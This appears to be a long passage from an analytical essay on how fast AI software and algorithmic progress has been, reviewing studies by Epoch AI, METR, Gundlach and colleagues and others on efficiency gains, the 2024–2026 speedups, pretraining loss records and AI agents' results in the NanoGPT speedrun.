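Unlike the others, MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. The first company to reach it may have used its compute inefficiently. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result came mainly from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The sixtyfold figure is useful for predicting how soon smaller developers can match a leading model, but it probably overstates how fast the best methods improve.

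Ho's own best guess is that software efficiency rises about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with their designs, which don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

### Removing the innovations one by one

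In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains came from. They started from the 2024 estimate, which implies that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They built a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

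They tested the functions inside the artificial neurons, how the model tracks word order, how it keeps its internal values stable, and the rules for adjusting it during training. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, would give a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold because their benefits overlapped. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times short of 22,000.

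Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but as a modern Transformer and one with older components got bigger, they improved at almost the same rate.

They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and added a calculation for the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling:

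| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. Both help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could reflect better data, many small innovations they missed or errors in their trends.

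Those trends are the weakest part of the study. The LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate roughly 100,000-fold beyond them. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two changes still account for most of the gain when the difference between the trends is made 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multipliers are much less certain than the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

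The 2024 paper had attributed much less of the progress to the Transformer, estimating a sevenfold gain, or about 20% of the total. It noted that this estimate could be too low if the Transformer also helped developers make good use of more compute, and the experiments suggest that it did.

### Software progress without new ideas

If a method saves more compute in larger runs, software can seem to keep improving even when nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no growth when compared with ordinary Transformers, because it is always about twice theirs.

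The 63% figure is based on training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. On the same trend, the apparent growth would be about 27% if compute only doubled each year, and zero if compute stayed fixed. Extra researchers would then have to find new methods to get any further gain, and the old headline rate would overstate how much they could achieve.

According to Epoch AI, existing models of a software intelligence explosion don't explicitly count the growth of training runs as a source of software progress, so they may overstate the contribution of research. Ho thinks this makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. He sees roughly a 15% chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient in a year. Automated researchers might find methods that greatly help at today's scale, though he suspects this is hard because people would probably have found them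 already.

Davidson agrees about the direction of the error but thinks it is small, because AI companies probably compare their methods with last year's rather than with LSTMs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods could match the resulting model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain on a fixed amount of compute is 2.5 times.

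In logarithmic terms, this correction makes software growth about a quarter slower. That may be small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the point at which progress can accelerate by itself. Eth and Davidson had already lowered their estimates to allow for a fixed stock of chips, so applying the full correction might count the same problem twice. The size of the correction depends on how fast a company's training runs have been growing, which companies rarely publish.

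Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of these methods as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide to the future. It says they could be used to argue for or against an intelligence explosion.

### What the word "algorithmic" covers

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, begins with three similar estimates. The first is the 2024 finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. The second is Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which means halving every six months. The third, based on the falling price of using openly available models, is about threefold a year, or halving every 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method can make a model cheaper to run without making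 it cheaper to train.

Byrnes separates improvements to the core learning algorithm from other kinds of progress. Within the core, he focuses on the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan scaling, relying largely on Gundlach and colleagues. He has a separate category for changes that he thinks don't really make sense as efficiency gains, including training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

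A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that these methods do count as efficiency gains, because they let a small model match a larger one trained without them. This is true of tasks the larger model can do. But the same reader noted that reinforcement learning had enabled advanced mathematics and programming far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4. If no feasible amount of pretraining would have produced those abilities, a compute saving describes the gain poorly, and estimates of that saving can be almost arbitrarily large.

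Measures based on pretraining loss have the opposite weakness, because they miss these gains completely. Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that all three had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. If ten times as much compute adds about 15 points, the total rise was equivalent to using about five times as much compute. Some of it may have come from more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning rather than better methods.

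### Whether better data counts as research

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all AI progress that more compute doesn't explain. He would count data as a separate category, and thinks it deserves much of the credit that now goes to algorithms. He counts few recent changes as major algorithmic advances, mainly reinforcement learning with checkable answers and the extra stage of training between pretraining and post-training. Both depend on good data.

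Patel and Han's experiment, which combined old and new training recipes with old and new text, supports him on pretraining. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest recipe came from the open model OLMo-2, and the newest text came from a much larger collection that a trained filter had selected for usefulness. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP.

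Patel and Han put the combined gain from better data and better recipes at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times in six years. Multiplying the 12-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes gives 44 times. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying separate gains exaggerates the total about threefold.

It is also well below the usual estimate of threefold a year, partly because the models were too small to benefit from methods that help only at scale. Many newer methods keep large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so they let developers use more compute rather than save it. Better data may matter less in large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without losing much. Patel and Han's 12-to-3.7 split is therefore a poor measure of what drives progress at the frontier.

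The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, scientific papers and computer code, did worse than the older text from Reddit links, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured how well models predicted a fixed kind of text, which would show little of the benefit of training on better material. So both studies can be right, although one emphasises data and the other the Transformer. In a follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's group estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year if data and model size stay fixed.

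Finding a better way to filter text is research, but most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages. They call this selection the consumption of a finite stock, because a developer can throw out the bad pages only once. Part of the gain from data therefore looks like an overhang that research uncovered. To improve the data further, developers need new text from people or AI systems, and generating it with AI takes compute.

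### Anthropic's figures on training compute

Scale seems to have driven most progress until 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60% to 95% of the gains in that period to more compute and training data, and the rest to new algorithms. In a study of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Better techniques mattered much more for smaller models, which some companies consistently made more efficiently than others.

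By contrast, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress in recent years had been so fast that it dominated the growth in models' capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its research.

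IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Outsiders had generally thought that it used more. Published estimates of software progress often rely on guesses about training compute. If those guesses were too high for Claude models, researchers attributed to compute some gains that came from Anthropic's software. The article also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If he is right, the assumption that all companies have equally good software is also wrong.

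Kaplan's figures are good evidence that a company can make a leading model without record-breaking training runs, but they don't show that the runs stopped growing. A company could go from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP without reaching the limit, and by the trend Gundlach and colleagues found, this alone would make its methods look about twice as efficient compared with LSTMs. The limit is also more than 7,000 times the 2023 budget in their calculation, so a model trained with somewhat less compute than the limit would still get nearly the full benefit of methods that work best at scale.

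The word "most" leaves further room for doubt. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. And if Anthropic distilled any of its models from larger ones, the training compute of those distilled models understates the total compute needed to create them.

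Anthropic's figures also cover only the compute used to train each model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that trains a leading model with a modest amount of compute may have used far more to work out how to train it. McCandlish expects AI to speed up progress as it takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Kaplan's disclosure makes that more plausible, but we can't tell from it how fast Anthropic could have improved its software if its total supply of chips had stayed the same.

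## What caused the faster progress since 2024

Most estimates of software progress average over many years, so they don't show when the pace changed. AI progress seems to have sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and again from about the end of 2025. The two speedups need separate explanations because AI systems helped AI researchers little during the first but a lot by the middle of the second.

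### The speedup that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a measure Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that a model has to solve by writing code.

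A curve that can bend will usually fit past results better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. Using only the results up to a certain point, it fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a particular date. It then checked their predictions for the next six months, added one more result and repeated the process.

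Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. An overhang would produce a jump like this, but the faster improvement afterwards needs a cause that continued for a year or more. Scaling up RL from a very low base could have been that cause.

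Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. It also couldn't separate the possible causes, because companies started using more inference compute, doing more RL and having models write out their reasoning all within a few months.

WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies have not been using RL to train models to work with only five attempts and no outside tools, as the test requires. If so, the speedup on other tests came from training on particular kinds of work and was not general. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into time horizons and also finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February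 2026. It adds little independent support because it uses the same test.

The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

METR's time horizons show how large the change was. According to akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's official estimate in February 2026 was that time horizons had doubled every 122.6 days for models since 2023, compared with every 182.7 days over the whole record. That is roughly eightfold growth a year, up from fourfold. The range for the recent figure was 99.6 to 149.1 days, or about 13-fold to 5-fold growth a year. The estimate had been 165.3 days before METR updated its method and added new models. When akimakimov looked only at the last six months, the doubling time was 45.5 days, or about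 260-fold growth a year. That figure is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on only a handful of new models.

### Too early for AI labour

Coding agents can't have caused the first speedup. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that it began at least 18 months before AI coding helped researchers. Popst doubts that AI sped up anyone's research at an AI company before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025. Popst bases this judgement on anecdotes, but METR's trial in early 2025, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, supports it.

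Progress can therefore become about twice as fast without any help from AI labour, so a doubling of the pace is not by itself a sign that AI is doing the research. This makes the second speedup harder to interpret. However, the first speedup lasted well over a year, and anyone who expects gains from new methods to disappear within months has to explain why these didn't.

### Todd's review of the evidence in spring 2026

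Public debate about the second speedup began with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd thought the most plausible of the four explanations described earlier were that Anthropic had been catching up or had used an unusually large training run, but he didn't rule out the others.

Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more programming and other practical tasks. A reader replied that the outside estimates also used Anthropic's scores, converted so that Mythos could be compared with models from OpenAI and Google. If the reader was right, Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not far ahead of the trend for the whole field, as would be expected if Anthropic were catching up.

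From Mythos's score on Anthropic's index, Todd also estimated that its time horizon was about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and about six hours at an 80% success rate. The 40-hour estimate was beyond METR's longest task, which was 30 hours. The six-hour estimate would again have meant six months of progress in two months, but it isn't separate evidence because it comes from the same index. Measuring the strongest models directly is still difficult, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

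Todd doubted that AI labour was the cause, because Greenblatt's estimates implied that progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, while Mythos seemed to reflect a tripling in speed. Anthropic staff's estimate of 4x was also for Mythos itself, which couldn't have helped much with its own development. Their February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2x.

Revenue also seemed to accelerate. Leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and combined growth can speed up even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold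 in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big models also landed above the trend. A lucky model or a single large training run would produce one high score, but faster research should produce several.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

By autumn, METR had more models to analyse, including some that Anthropic hadn't released. It estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new pace as about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

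This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. With the public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace never changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the internal models rule this out and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The later models therefore passed Todd's test.

There may still have been a step. When dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models and redrew the lines, the scores fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. On this reading, part of Anthropic's gain happened once and part is continuing, and a single straight line through all the recent models mixes the two. Two of the internal models also have the same dates as public ones, from which dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so,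 there is less independent evidence of a faster pace than the number of points on the chart suggests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is evidence against an unusually large training run explaining the whole year's acceleration, though one may still have helped Mythos. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

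Greenblatt's formula suggests that something besides AI labour must have contributed. Even if AI had made all research labour 1.4 times as productive at the beginning of 2026, as he estimated for engineers, overall progress would have been only about 1.14 times as fast. For AI labour to account for 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the earlier pace, uplift would have to be between 3.5 and 4 if experiment compute stayed on its old path. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 would explain about half of the acceleration. Uplift may have grown since Kwa wrote in July, and Greenblatt's weights may be wrong. More compute for experiments could also explain the rest, as Tadepalli argues.

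Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but that they saw "signs of life" that it soon might. This is consistent with a large speedup in which people still make the main decisions, but less consistent with the idea that AI is already replacing the researchers who find new training methods.

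### A late arrival of the same speedup

A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments on LessWrong, offers an explanation that requires very little AI labour. The pace of the best models across the industry roughly doubled in 2024, almost entirely because OpenAI's models started improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's pace did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public index without including any internal models.

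OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, but the industry as a whole did not double its pace twice. nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale RL for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because agents weren't good enough at the time.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would look in the data:

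| Points gained per year | Early 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Anthropic's pace doubles between 2025 and 2026. But the pace at the frontier rises only from 14 to 18, a factor of 1.3, because OpenAI leads in 2025 and Anthropic leads in 2026. METR's own figures are similar, with a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers together. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two other explanations for that gap. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also listed an unusually slow earlier pace as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller. A company that had yet to benefit from RL would have had such a pace.

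Anthropic was already using RL for reasoning before late 2025, which weakens this account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could reason at length before answering. The explanation therefore depends on when Anthropic's RL became large, which outsiders don't know. METR knows more because Anthropic showed it internal data on RL and on the compute used for each kind of training, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its judgement therefore deserves some weight, but the public can't check how well it dealt with this alternative.

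Which explanation is right affects what to expect from full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models provide more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. He argues that if progress has become faster, at least one of these steps must be stronger than people thought. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the speedup should therefore conclude that research effort is producing more progress than before, and he gives RL as an example.

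That reply is only partly convincing. If RL offered a limited supply of easy gains, each hour of research would have produced unusually large improvements until those gains ran out, and smaller ones afterwards. A sceptic could therefore accept that returns were high over the past two years without expecting them to stay high.

Davidson also thinks the evidence rules out the strictest views on compute bottlenecks, because labour roughly doubled the pace of progress while compute growth did not speed up. But METR's finding about compute growth concerned training compute. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded its experiment compute to match its more productive researchers, labour and experiment compute grew together, and the speedup is much weaker evidence that labour can accelerate progress without faster compute growth. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute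 will slow progress later.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss are a different kind of evidence, because a company can't improve them by doing more RL. Pachocki proposed when he published them that companies use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards. He argues that most of the methods behind modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

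OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. At each point in a text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.9 and the next a probability of 0.5, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.105 and 0.693, and the log-perplexity is their average, about 0.40. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

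The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss should take a larger multiple of compute than the last. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model shown on the chart, so the sevenfold increase in the rate does not depend on that model, but the steeper line covers less than a year of releases.

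The earlier line is almost flat during the years when scores on capability tests began rising faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

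The clearest example is Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By the conversion that Cunningham and his colleagues used, those 22 points correspond to about a thirtyfold increase in effective compute. Pretraining loss alone would have shown almost none of this progress. Kaplan raises this as a drawback of using loss to limit the pace of AI, although he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

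For the same reason, the sevenfold change in 2026 doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. But it suggests that the second speedup differs from the first, at least at OpenAI. A late benefit from RL might explain Anthropic's test scores, but it can't explain why OpenAI's base models suddenly became better at predicting code.

### How far to trust the test set

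Private code is a good test because a model is less likely to have seen it in training than public text, and having seen a text can lower the model's loss on it. But this test uses only one company's code. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. If the company included more code, or code more like its own, its loss would fall faster on this test than on other text.

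Patel and Han ran into the same problem when they compared different collections of training text. They used tests of ability instead of measuring loss on a fixed text, because a model trained on similar text would have an advantage. The models in OpenAI's chart probably also learned from different data, so some of the fall may reflect a closer match between the training data and the test. This would be a much less serious concern if OpenAI measured the same models on novels or legal documents and found an equally sudden change.

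Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, which can distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the values of −ln(probability) add up to 30 for each. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 95 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.300 and 0.316. That difference equals most of a year's progress at the old pace. GPT-4o splits text differently from OpenAI's earlier models, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Because the change came in 2024, it could have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it wouldn't by itself have produced a sudden fall in 2026.

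OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz reports that Ord is concerned the chart's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible. Kaplan has since published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. This makes it less likely that the general improvement is specific to OpenAI's test, though it doesn't confirm the size or date of the change in that test.

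### Why the loss began to fall faster

If the change is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI started training its base models with much more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models had the loss that older methods would have produced with the same compute, bigger training runs would be enough to explain the fall. If their loss was lower, OpenAI must also have found better methods or data. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because it saw the company's internal figures, but no outsider has published anything comparable for OpenAI.

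Model size seems to have mattered. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its usual models, in February 2025. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. Part of the steep fall in loss therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level it had already reached with an expensive model.

This also fits gw's account, in which OpenAI cleared a two-year backlog of pretraining research, and the dates are consistent with it. OpenAI's Spud model arrived close to the break in the chart, and gw puts the gap between it and GPT-6.2 at five or six months. Outside estimates usually put the very largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time after Spud for at least one larger run on its spare chips, and perhaps several overlapping ones. gw thinks METR was wrong to leave this explanation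 out of its analysis.

The fall should slow once the backlog is used up. It hadn't slowed by November, when the chart showed a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's unreleased model. But one more model is not much evidence, especially if OpenAI trained it with even more compute.

Better data could have contributed too. But the gains that Patel and Han measured came gradually over six years, which doesn't explain why one company's loss would start to fall seven times faster in a single month. Better data would explain this sudden change more easily if OpenAI had been saving it, along with other improvements, for its next successful run.

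AI-assisted research has a similar timing problem. OpenAI's researchers were not yet using coding agents heavily at the start of 2026, and any model released in February or March must have been pretrained before that, so AI labour can't have done much to cause the break. It could have helped a good deal with later models, since researchers relied on agents much more by the summer. Pachocki expects AI to contribute far more to pretraining from 2027. If AI labour is taking over from the backlog as the source of progress, the loss should keep falling quickly after the old problems are fixed and the spare chips are in use, even among models trained with the same amount of compute.

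## Whether AI is finding new ideas or collecting existing ones

Once a backlog of old ideas is used up, AI labour can keep progress going only if it produces new ones. An AI system that has read almost everything might instead make fast progress by combining published results that nobody had put together. These unconnected results are a knowledge overhang. Gains from them slow down as the useful combinations run out, whereas a continuing supply of new ideas could speed up research permanently.

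A knowledge overhang is harder to use up than a stock of spare chips, because each discovery can be combined with everything people already know. A field with 100 known methods has 4,950 possible pairs, and ten new methods add another 1,045. Most pairs are worthless, but the supply of good ones could last for years. If each discovery starts to take more resources than the one before, the overhang is probably running low.

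### Where the NanoGPT records came from

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Anyone who sets a record publishes the code, so outsiders can see where each improvement came from. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

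METR (2026) classified every record in two ways, with help from Claude Code. It rated how non-obvious each idea was, from shallow (such as upgrading a software library) through moderate and deep to a breakthrough that other developers widely adopted. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. METR also recorded where each idea came from:

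| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, faster code for part of the Transformer | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | A pattern of connections between layers, taken from another type of network | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model during training | 1.6 times |

Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants began by using what other researchers had already published, and had to invent more once they had caught up. In a July follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of human labour in the early period and about $2,500 since. The early figure leaves out the work of the researchers who published the ideas contestants used. Both estimates are rough, since they rely on interviews with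 two contributors and an AI judge's guesses about the rest.

This is what a knowledge overhang looks like as it runs out. But training speed then doubled again while the cost of a 1% speedup stayed at about $2,500, so people were still finding new ideas, though each speedup cost much more than before.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent improved how the chips share the work, two sped up low-level code, and one changed the training schedule. The last also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. But four human records picked at random from the same period would look much the same, so this is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people.

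Contamination makes even these four records hard to interpret. A model's training data may have included the contest's code or the paper behind a trick, in which case the model is reproducing a known idea. Starting an agent from the latest record deals with the problem of contest code, but not of papers. Public accounts also leave out failures, so nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts the agents made, how much compute they used or how closely people directed them.

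The contest also uses a tiny model by commercial standards. It has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Some tricks that work at this size will be useless in much larger models. Muon did carry over, and the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were both trained with it.

### What agents find on their own

METR ran agents itself so that failures would be counted too. It gave six agents up to $10,000 each, including chips, and five days to beat a training-speed record from March 2026. It then re-ran their solutions many times to rule out luck. The best two agents, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have made it about 4% faster. Two older models made no improvement distinguishable from noise.

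The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which rearranged the same few settings. METR compares such an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. It may find the easy improvements faster and more cheaply than a person, but more time won't help it find the harder ones.

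More capable models can get closer to the best human result. In August, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. They had no internet access and were told only that a better method existed. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

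These agents had an easier task than METR's, because they started well behind the record and could catch up by rediscovering what people had already found. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the best models did better because they ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas when other changes might have made them useful. An AI company could benefit from that skill as long as it had ideas to test. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the lack of new ideas was a limit of the models or a result of the narrow contest.

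### Discovery rates in three fields

If AI were producing many more discoveries, the total number should rise whether or not anyone credits AI. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a rise in public data on cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, using January 2026 as the likely turning point. The clearest rise is in reports of software vulnerabilities. The last column below converts the figures for part of 2026 to a yearly rate:

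| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

New entries also rose in two databases that cover software more widely. By early August, they had already matched the total for all of 2025 in the US national database and considerably exceeded it in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose much less. One count was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all reported flaws rose by 45%. Attackers may not have caught up yet, but many of the new finds are probably minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12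 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

An overhang is also easiest to see in bug-hunting. Many of these bugs were already in old code, and each can be found only once. The rate of discovery could stay high only if programmers kept adding new bugs or better models kept finding subtler ones.

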